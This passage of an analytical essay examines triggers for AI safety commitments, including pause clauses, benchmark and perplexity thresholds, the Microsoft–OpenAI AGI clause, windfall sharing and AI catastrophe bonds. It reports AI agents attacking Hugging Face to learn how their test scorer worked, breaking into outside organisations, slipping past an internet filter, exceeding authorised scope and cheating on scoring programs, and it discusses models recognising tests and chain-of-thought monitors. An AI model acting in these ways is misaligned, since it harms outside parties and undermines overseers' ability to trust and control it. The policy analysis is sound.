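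These percentages are grades for documents, and some of the criteria may be impossible to meet honestly, since a company that cannot estimate the chance of a disaster gains little by setting a limit on it. The grades are also weak evidence of how companies behave. A framework that promises a numerical limit should score higher on precision than one that does not, even if the company then releases a model that exceeds the limit.

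### Conditions tied to rivals

Some commitments also depend on what competitors do, like the escape clause that Karnofsky proposed.

Anthropic's earlier policy, as METR quotes it, was stricter. If a model needed a level of security that Anthropic had not yet reached, the company would pause training of any model at least as capable until it reached that level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

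The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a provision about safeguards rather than pauses. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the situation has really changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

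How reasonable such a condition is depends on the danger. Suppose criminals could design a weapon using either of two companies' models. Once one company has released its model without safeguards, the other improves safety little by withholding its own. Now suppose each company's model has an independent 10% chance of escaping control and causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 19% if both companies go ahead and 10% if one of them pauses. A rival's recklessness does not reduce the risk from a company's own model, so competition is a weaker reason to go ahead in this case, unless pausing would let someone much less careful take the lead.

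A condition that requires a company to pause only if it has a significant lead also doesn't apply when two companies are level, which is probably when it is needed most. Neither company has to pause then, even if both would prefer that both did. A lead is hard to measure too, because companies keep their newest models private. OpenAI's condition is easier to verify in one respect, since a rival's release is public.

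Rivals can affect a threshold in less obvious ways. Meta promises to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk. If a competitor's model already enables the same scenario, Meta's model may no longer do so uniquely. Google DeepMind may accept its security as adequate if, for example, it matches what others apply to similar models, so a general decline in security could lower the standard. OpenAI's test for help with biological weapons avoids this problem by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that doesn't change when other companies release dangerous models.

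### What stopped work in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic did stop or delay work in 2026, sometimes at considerable cost.

| Date | Company | What it stopped or held back | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on GPT-6 Astra that lacked stricter controls | Judgement about a preset capability threshold |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning aimed at deployment | Incident |
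| Described 31 August | Anthropic | External hacking tests, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Probably incidents |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Incident |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Judgement about internal test results |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Six-week delay | Probably judgement |

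OpenAI's August pause in training followed the attack on Hugging Face, which its technical report dates to 11 to 13 July. The company worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. It announced the two-week pause on 18 August and, according to its post *Path to Astra*, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Its own suspensions, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, came soon afterwards.

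OpenAI's September pause also followed a breach outside the test environment, but accounts differ on which one. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected the pause with incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

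An incident is closer to the harm than a benchmark score is, so it is harder to dismiss. But like the death counts in the pandemic bonds, it triggers a response only after the danger has appeared. The pauses differed in length and scope, which suggests that the companies worked out their responses after the incidents.

The closest thing to a preset trigger was OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Under the rule, which METR quotes, OpenAI must halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out Astra reaching the threshold, and paused internal work that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, but limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

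The threshold led to a partial pause, tighter controls and a restricted release, and OpenAI acted before it was certain that the model had crossed it. But the threshold describes a capability in words, so OpenAI itself decided when the evidence was strong enough and which controls were sufficient to resume. An outsider could not have made either decision from any published score.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the closest case to a company acting on the kind of bad test result that xAI disregarded. However, the reports mention no pass mark that OpenAI had set beforehand. The decision also followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had repeatedly exceeded their authorised limits, so the same result might have mattered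 less a year earlier.

Anthropic's delay of 30 November is harder to classify. A preset trigger would normally hold a model back until the company met some condition. This delay was measured in weeks, so it looks more like a judgement about how long the work would take, though an incident or a test result may have prompted it.

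## Can AI capability be measured well enough to carry a trigger?

A trigger tied to an AI model's abilities needs a score that reflects the model rather than how it was tested. In 2026, scores for the leading models often changed greatly depending on the software around the model, how testers treated cheating, and the quality of the questions. Even an accurate score would not show how much harm the model could do. OpenAI has proposed basing limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity avoids several problems with benchmarks, but it is less directly related to any particular harm.

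### Two scores on one day

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

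The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game, records earlier moves and passes on the model's choices. ARC Prize got the lower score with a standard harness that does not depend on the developer. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game.

If a safety framework required stronger safeguards at 80%, whether Astra needed them would depend on the choice of harness. The standard harness is better for comparing developers, and ARC Prize treats its result as the like-for-like figure. But it is probably too weak for judging danger, since a criminal would use whatever harness worked best, so a threshold on the standard score could trigger safeguards too late. A threshold on the higher score could trigger them too early if nobody outside the developer had a comparable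 harness. A model could also cross the threshold after its release, without having changed, if someone built a better harness.

### When a model cheats

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes 50% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task.

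A hypothetical example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 40 hours. It completes three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes the attempts with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so it would be below 40 hours, 40 hours and above 40 hours, respectively.

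Two of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would have set off a trigger at 40 hours, but the lowest would not. Counting cheating as failure may set off the trigger too late, because a model that found a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success may set off the trigger too early, because exploiting a scoring flaw doesn't show that a model can do a week of engineering. But a tendency to cheat can be a warning sign in itself. METR concluded that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July mainly to learn how the scorer in their own test worked.

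METR did not consider its June figures robust, and it regards any estimate above 16 hours from its current tasks as unreliable. Those tasks therefore could not reliably show whether a model had reached a threshold of 40 hours.

### Faulty and exhausted tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real programming problems that uses automatic tests to check whether a model has fixed a bug. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of these (about 82), the tests rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84% on the whole benchmark, and a trigger set at 90% would never fire.

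OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass even a faulty test, because the original fix passes it. Memorization can therefore make a trigger fire too early, while faulty tests can make it fire too late or not at all. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Of two equally capable models, the one whose developer had carefully removed the problems from its training data would probably score lower. A newer benchmark does not necessarily help, since OpenAI also found faulty problems when it audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

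Tests also become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, whose Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

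A 50% threshold would have fired at some point in those 14 months and could have served well as a single alarm. It would be useless for a later, more dangerous model, because every leading model would already be above it and there would be almost no room for a higher one. A rule that required new safeguards each time the best score doubled could never fire again once a model had passed 50%.

Correcting a benchmark also creates a difficulty for rules that cite it. Epoch's update to FrontierMath dealt with errors in 42% of the problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. A rule from 2025 that named a score of 50% would need to specify whether later corrections to the test apply.

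Any of these triggers may also stay silent if a dangerous model recognises the test.

### Does a high score mean more harm?

Even on a benchmark with none of these faults, a high score would still be a proxy for harm. The best evidence on how good a proxy it is comes from biology.

The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions, many about practical problems such as finding out why an experiment failed. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, which would have far exceeded a trigger set at expert level.

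*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in the laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the study randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. They attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic material. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole sequence, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance.

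The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI assistance could therefore have reduced the chance of success by a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers did this analysis after seeing the main result, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

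The trial gives some reason to think that a trigger tied to expert-level scores on virology questions would go off too early, if the harm in question is novices completing this kind of work. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, the trial would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Participants had only a few weeks, and the trial did not test trained biologists, who might be better at judging which advice to follow.

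The study's largest limit is that it tested models from mid-2025, and developers had released much stronger ones by the time the results appeared. If a developer had to wait for such a slow test before adding safeguards, people might use the model for months without them.

The gap between written scores and laboratory results may also change. A model that watches a novice through a camera and corrects their technique could help far more than one that answers typed questions, although both might get the same score on a written test. To know what a score means, researchers would need to repeat the trial as models and their users change.

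### Two proposals for capability limits

Despite these problems, on 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed limits based on capability. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from building its successors without people, and a broader effort to pace the most advanced models. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he also announced Anthropic's six-week delay in the essay and said no safety incident had caused it.

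A law could limit the compute that companies use to make models more capable, or it could stop them from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds and wants a qualified agency to set them, but does not propose specific levels. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes the idea as a system of checkpoints, in which a developer whose model reached a threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before going further.

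Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 proposed to cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. It initially used a compute threshold to identify them, together with tests of revenue and spending. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic wanted to move to capability thresholds over time because dangerous models would probably need less and less compute.

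An agency could replace a saturated benchmark or correct a faulty one without waiting for a new law. It would also choose the threshold instead of the developer, who has to pay for the response when the threshold is crossed. But an agency that can revise a threshold can also relax it under pressure, as thrift regulators did in the 1980s. The blogger thezvi doubts that mandatory tests and audits would have much force, and wants Anthropic to explain how a law could strengthen them.

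The speed limit in Amodei's outline also needs a measure of capability. Once a company had a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next generation, except for safety work, and the agency could lengthen the wait. Somebody would have to decide whether a new model was "much" more capable, and a developer might get different results with two harnesses, as with Astra.

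UA.News reports that for the first 14 days after training any model, Anthropic will not use it for research that would make AI more capable. Because the wait applies to every model, it requires no capability score, so a testing error cannot cause it to miss a dangerous model. It also delays harmless models, which may be acceptable for two weeks but would be much harder to justify for a year.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's proposal. They call for limits on how smart superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would also have to show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman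 think perplexity "used alongside other evaluations" is the most promising basis for those thresholds.

They want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, roughly how well people can see and understand what a model is doing. Eight days earlier, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had given the example of developers agreeing not to cross a limit until they had a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

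That condition is as hard to measure as capability. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes, citing Reuters, that Pachocki did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki also expects that as perplexity falls further, current methods of checking a model's aims will work less well and models will more often recognise tests. Developers would then have to demonstrate monitorability while their methods for doing so were becoming less reliable.

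OpenAI's plan is also vaguer than Amodei's about enforcement. It calls for shared industry standards but gives government no role and names no penalty. Altman called it "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### What perplexity measures

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, in units called nats. A token that the model considered 50% likely adds 0.69 nats, while one that it considered 1% likely adds 4.6. Averaging over all *N* tokens gives the log-perplexity:

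log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

perplexity = *e*^(log-perplexity)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens, the losses average 1.39 nats and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

OpenAI measures this before it teaches the model to hold conversations or reason through problems, using text it keeps out of training. The text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table gives the figures Pachocki published, with perplexities calculated assuming he used natural logarithms.

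| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability he associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Model that OpenAI gave open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

A trigger based on perplexity avoids several of the errors described above. The evaluator needs no harness for games or tools and does not have to decide what counts as cheating. A few faulty lines among many thousands make little difference to the average. Perplexity also remained useful as benchmarks changed. Pachocki notes that most modern benchmarks would make little sense for GPT-2, and that GPT-4 largely saturated the benchmarks from GPT-2's time.

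Perplexity has two advantages over training compute. It reflects better data and methods as well as larger training runs, so a developer who made equally good predictions with half the compute would get the same score. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee who called it much better than compute alone for this reason. A developer can also track perplexity during training and could stop before it reached an agreed limit.

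### One text, two perplexities

Scores from different developers are harder to compare, because their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, may split the same text differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 2,000 nats on the same document, which means they give the whole document the same probability and so predict it equally well. If the first model's tokenizer splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the second's into 800, the first model's loss is 2 nats per token and the second's is 2.5.

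| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 2,000 nats | 2,000 nats |
| Tokens | 1,000 | 800 |
| Log-perplexity | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 12.2 |
| Loss per byte, if the document has 4,000 bytes | 0.5 nats | 0.5 nats |

The second model looks much worse because it spreads the same loss over fewer tokens. A rule that applied at a perplexity of 10 or less would cover the first model but not the second. A developer could move its model across that threshold by changing the tokenizer.

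Dividing the loss by the number of bytes in the text solves this problem, because a digital document has the same number of bytes however a model splits it. In this example, both models have a loss of 0.5 nats per byte, or about 0.72 bits. When Microsoft published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for one of its models, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, suggested reporting bits per byte. Microsoft could compare its log-perplexity directly with OpenAI's because it used the same tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test text, access that Suleyman called a special case.

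Even when bytes are counted, the result depends on which text is used. A model trained on a lot of similar code will do better on OpenAI's text than an equally capable model that wasn't. Pachocki concedes that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what they trained on. Nobody else can check a company's figures if only that company has the test text, but if every developer receives it, some may train on it, deliberately or by accident.

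### What perplexity leaves out

The measure covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but developers add many abilities later. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning through a problem in writing greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Yet METR's January 2026 table put GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, released before GPT-5.2, at 214 minutes. METR later lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%, which hardly affects the comparison.

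A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore not have been triggered while models went from completing tasks of a few minutes to completing tasks of several hours. It might have worked better in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly again. Some of the apparent pattern could also come from how perplexity was measured. Thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4, and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. Thezvi doubts this but notes that the amount of held-out text was small.

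Later thresholds are also hard to space, because no model can predict a text perfectly and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's text is 0.60. A fall in log-perplexity from 0.99 to 0.91 then removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 is the same size but removes half of what is left, and could bring a much larger gain in ability. Evenly spaced thresholds could therefore allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability between checks. If the floor is 0.70 instead, a threshold at 0.68 would never be reached.

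Developers normally want their models to do well on tests, but a limit would also give them a reason to make their perplexity look poor. They could do less pretraining and put more effort into the later stages that the measure ignores. They could also make the model's predictions less confident. A model that gives the right token a 60% chance instead of 90% has about five times the loss on it, although it would still choose the same token. An auditor with full access to the model could probably correct for the lowered confidence. Moving work to the later stages would be harder to object to, because developers have good commercial reasons to do that anyway.

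### Better prediction and danger

Even a perfect measure of prediction would mix dangerous abilities with harmless ones, because the loss is an average over all the text. One model might lower its loss on company code by getting better at guessing variable names and comment layout. Another might improve as much by better understanding how programs fail, which would also help it find security holes. The second model would be more useful to a hacker, even though both had the same loss.

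A developer could also make a model safer without changing its score. If it removed papers on dangerous viruses from the training data, the model would know less about them but would probably predict OpenAI's code about as well as before. Training the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, or guarding its weights against theft, would not affect the base model's score. A model that is good at predicting what people write will also predict their mistakes. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites researchers at Google DeepMind as saying that a low perplexity does not prove that a model is right.

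Pachocki argues that progress in prediction has repeatedly brought abilities that nobody expected. He does not claim that perplexity measures any particular danger. The list of models is some evidence for his argument, but as thezvi also points out, later training increased and researchers became more skilled over the same years that perplexity improved. There are too few models to separate these effects and tell how much of the gain came from better prediction.

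He expects important new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70 but says he does not know what they will be. If he is right, a perplexity threshold would suit a rule about unknown abilities better than a rule about a known danger, such as help with biological weapons. A developer that reached the threshold would have reason to test its model more thoroughly, but the number would not help it decide which dangers to test for.

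## Can contracts about advanced AI find a workable trigger?

For almost seven years, Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract with terms that depended on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most of the work people do, had been reached. They changed the test for AGI twice, then replaced it with fixed dates and a cap on payments. A proposal for sharing extreme AI profits has a better trigger because it is tied to profit, which is what would be shared. Catastrophe bonds for AI would need a measurable event that reliably accompanies large losses, and nobody has yet found one that the market accepts.

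### What the AGI clause switched off

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI agreed to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement through the companies' later announcements. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This suited OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity.

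The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026)). This is hard to measure. For example, the definition does not settle whether a system would count as AGI if it could do 60% of paid work better than people but did only 30% because the law kept it out of medicine and the courts.

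According to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hardly noticed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed such claims as "senseless benchmark hacking" and wanted to see the world economy grow by 10% instead.

OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, which would be about $4 billion a year on revenue of $20 billion. Most of those payments would stop once AGI was declared, and until late 2025 OpenAI could declare it without any outside check. The contract therefore gave OpenAI a financial reason to want its models to score high, whereas developers that test their own models for danger tend to want low scores.

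### From profit to a panel to a calendar

The companies reportedly adopted a more concrete test in 2023. Willison recounts The Information's report that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Accountants can measure profit, but this test concerned the *ability* to generate it, so somebody would have had to forecast profit if OpenAI declared AGI before earning it. The bigger problem is that profit depends on prices, costs and competition as well as on what a system can do. A system that could do nearly all office work might earn little if rivals sold equally good ones cheaply, while a much more limited chatbot might eventually bring in $100 billion from advertising.

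The test makes more sense as protection for investors. It measured fairly directly whether OpenAI could pay them what it had promised, and Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI could. A Microsoft memo from January 2023 put the target return on its $13 billion investment at $92 billion, rising by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it (California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*). Four such increases would take it to about $191 billion. If the profit test followed entitlements like this one, the threshold for "AGI" would have more than doubled for reasons unrelated to AI. Nadella confirmed the memo's figures in court but said the return could just as easily have been zero, GeekWire reports.

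In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed instead to have an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). The deal also made the panel's decision matter less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Verification would still end the revenue share, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would expire in 2030 anyway.

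The panel guarded against a premature declaration of AGI, which OpenAI had a financial reason to make. It could not correct a failure to declare AGI after OpenAI had reached it, because the panel reviewed only declarations that OpenAI had made. The announcement did not name the panel's members or specify what evidence they would have to consider. In February 2026 the companies said the contract's definition of AGI had not changed. If the definition still used the 2019 wording, the experts could have disagreed about it as widely as Altman and Nadella did.

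Reuters compares the clause with drug company mergers, in which the buyer may owe a further payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a medicine by a certain date. The approval is also a judgement, but the agency reviews medicines under its own rules whether or not a payment depends on the result. The AGI panel would have had to develop its methods while deciding a dispute worth billions.

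Reuters also cites catastrophe bonds, which it says moved towards concrete, observable triggers after disputes such as a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane. But by 2014 most insurers had switched to payouts based on their own losses.

The companies gave up on the test in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a total cap. Willison concluded from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause was dead, and the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* also connects the phrase with the clause. GeekWire, citing The Information, puts the cap at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion in revenue at a 20% rate. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

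| Version | Test | Who decides | What ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology |
| 2023, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI, as far as is known | Much the same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's declaration of AGI | Independent panel | Revenue share, exclusivity, access to research methods |
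| April 2026 | Dates and a payment cap | Nobody needs to | Payments by 2030, licence in 2032 |

Both companies can now plan around a date and a running total, which matters especially to OpenAI as it prepares to sell shares to the public. In exchange, they gave up the clause's original purpose, though most of that had already gone in October 2025, when Microsoft gained rights to models built after AGI. By April the remaining dispute was mainly about money, and a fixed date works well for that.

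Altman has said that OpenAI no longer makes deals that end when AGI is achieved, because he expects it soon. But some contracts may still use AGI as a trigger. Reuters, again citing The Information, reports that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI.

### Profit as a trigger for sharing

Profit works better as a trigger in the commitment that *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes for AI companies. A company that signs it agrees to donate part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. The report's indicative threshold is a yearly profit of at least 1% of the world's economic output. A company approaching that threshold would owe small amounts, and the amount would grow with its profits.

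Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year, which puts the line at $1 trillion. Suppose also that a company must donate 1% of its profits between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and 20% of anything above that. A company with $300 billion in profit would owe $2 billion. One with $1.5 trillion would owe $109 billion.

Because the threshold is a share of world output, it rises with growth and inflation. A fixed sum would become easier to reach over time, much as a fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. The donations also come out of the same profits that trigger them. A company without extraordinary profits has no windfall to share, so the clause cannot miss a windfall in the way that a pressure reading can miss a flood. Companies could still cheat, for instance by moving profits to an affiliate that had not signed, but tax authorities have long experience with this tactic.

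Like Karnofsky's if-then commitments, the clause is easiest to sign before anyone knows whether it will matter. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law allows directors to accept it, partly because the event is so unlikely that the expected cost is low. Signing could also improve a company's relations with its staff, customers and governments.

Profit is a weaker guide to some of the problems the donations are meant to relieve, such as unemployment. With the figures above, a single company that earned $5 trillion would owe $809 billion, but ten companies that split the same profit equally would owe $40 billion in total, even though they might put just as many people out of work. If competition were fierce enough, most of the gains would go to customers as lower prices, and no company would owe anything.

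Profit is a much worse proxy for danger. An earlier version, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), described windfall profits as ones that a company could not earn without a transformative breakthrough in AI. Even if that is right, a company can make such a breakthrough long before it profits from it. A safeguard triggered by profit may therefore come too late to be useful, whereas a late donation still helps people who have lost their jobs.

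### Catastrophe bonds for AI

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds. If a defined AI disaster occurred, the bonds' investors would lose their money, which would fund compensation. Ordinary insurers have no long record of losses to help them price such disasters, and a single one could exceed an insurer's capital. Regulators could require a minimum amount of cover as a condition of developing advanced AI.

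Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger:

- Court awards would match a developer's liability closely, but victims and investors might wait years for a final judgment.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own, would allow quick payment. Somebody would first have to work out which events reliably indicate a catastrophe.
- Total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments over which company was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of careless ones.

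Early bonds might combine technical and legal triggers, for example by moving money into escrow after a technical failure and paying it out once a court confirms liability.

Their price starts from a guess that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year. Investors want more than that for taking on an unfamiliar risk, so Reti and Weil add four to six times the expected loss:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year.

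Investors would therefore receive five to seven times what they expected to lose. The risk margin on Jamaica's last two bonds was about three to five times the modelled loss, and those investors could use more than a century of hurricane records.

Reti and Weil then suppose that five developers each pay about $10 million a year. If the annual price is 10% to 14% of the cover, that $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. Repeating the calculation with other expected losses shows that the result depends almost entirely on the initial guess at the expected loss.

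| Expected loss per year | Coupon | Cover for $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% to 3.5% | $1.4 billion to $2 billion |
| 2% | 10% to 14% | $357 million to $500 million |
| 5% | 25% to 35% | $143 million to $200 million |

Ordinary insurers might provide cover on the original scale for less. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reports from conversations with insurers that some might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars for about 6% to 10% of the limit a year, if the law required it. He expects the market to fail well above $500 million. This suggests that bonds would add most at sizes well above the proposed starting point, though Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business and so has an interest in the comparison. Reti and Weil think that regulation and growing confidence could take the bond market to between $3 billion and $5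 billion within years.

### Letting the developer write the trigger

A related proposal, for "AI risk bonds", would let each developer define the event that triggers its own bond. The bonds would cover misbehaviour by present-day systems, such as exploiting loopholes in a task or persistently inventing facts. The rationale is that any official list of triggers would soon be out of date, and that writing a trigger makes a developer think through what could go wrong. Independent auditors would rate the developer and its trigger, and investors would set the price.

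The proposal includes a simple economic model. If a safe investment returns 4% and investors see a 2% chance that an AI bond will wipe out their money, the bond must pay about 6.1% to match the safe investment on average (1.04 ÷ 0.98). If they see a 5% chance, it must pay about 9.5%. Cautious investors would want more in either case. A developer that makes its system safer can therefore borrow more cheaply.

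A developer can also gain by making its system easier to understand. The model treats the system's impact as a bell-shaped distribution of outcomes, and the bond pays out if the impact is bad enough. If the average impact is 0 on a scale of harm and benefit, the trigger is −4, and the spread (the *s* of a logistic distribution) is 2, the chance of a payout is about 12%. If better information narrows the spread to 1, the chance falls to about 2%, although the average is unchanged.

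In this model, the bond responds to the harm itself, so there is no proxy and no basis risk. A real bond would need an observable event as its trigger, and choosing that event is the difficult part.

Investors cannot be relied on to reject a weak trigger. They would dislike a vague one, because they could not tell when they might lose their money, but a clear trigger that hardly ever fires is good for them, and in the model it lowers the return they demand. A developer that chose such a trigger could raise money cheaply and advertise that it was covered, while its victims would get nothing. Auditors could give the trigger a low rating, but only if they assessed how well it protected victims, and bond investors do not pay for that information.

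### What event would the trigger use?

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways to cover the failure of an AI model on which many companies depend. It ranked catastrophe bonds fifth by how soon they were likely to appear, ahead of only a government guarantee. It found no accepted parametric trigger. Unlike a hurricane, a faulty model has no measurable strength that tends to rise with the damage.

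Leung and colleagues consider an outage, the withdrawal of a model and a developer's published account of a failure as triggers, and warn that none may correspond well to insured losses. A model could be offline for a day and cause little loss because its customers had switched to a rival. Another could give slightly wrong drug doses for six months without any outage. The developer also controls withdrawal, so it might withdraw a model too readily if doing so released money to it, or wait too long if doing so raised the price of its next bond.

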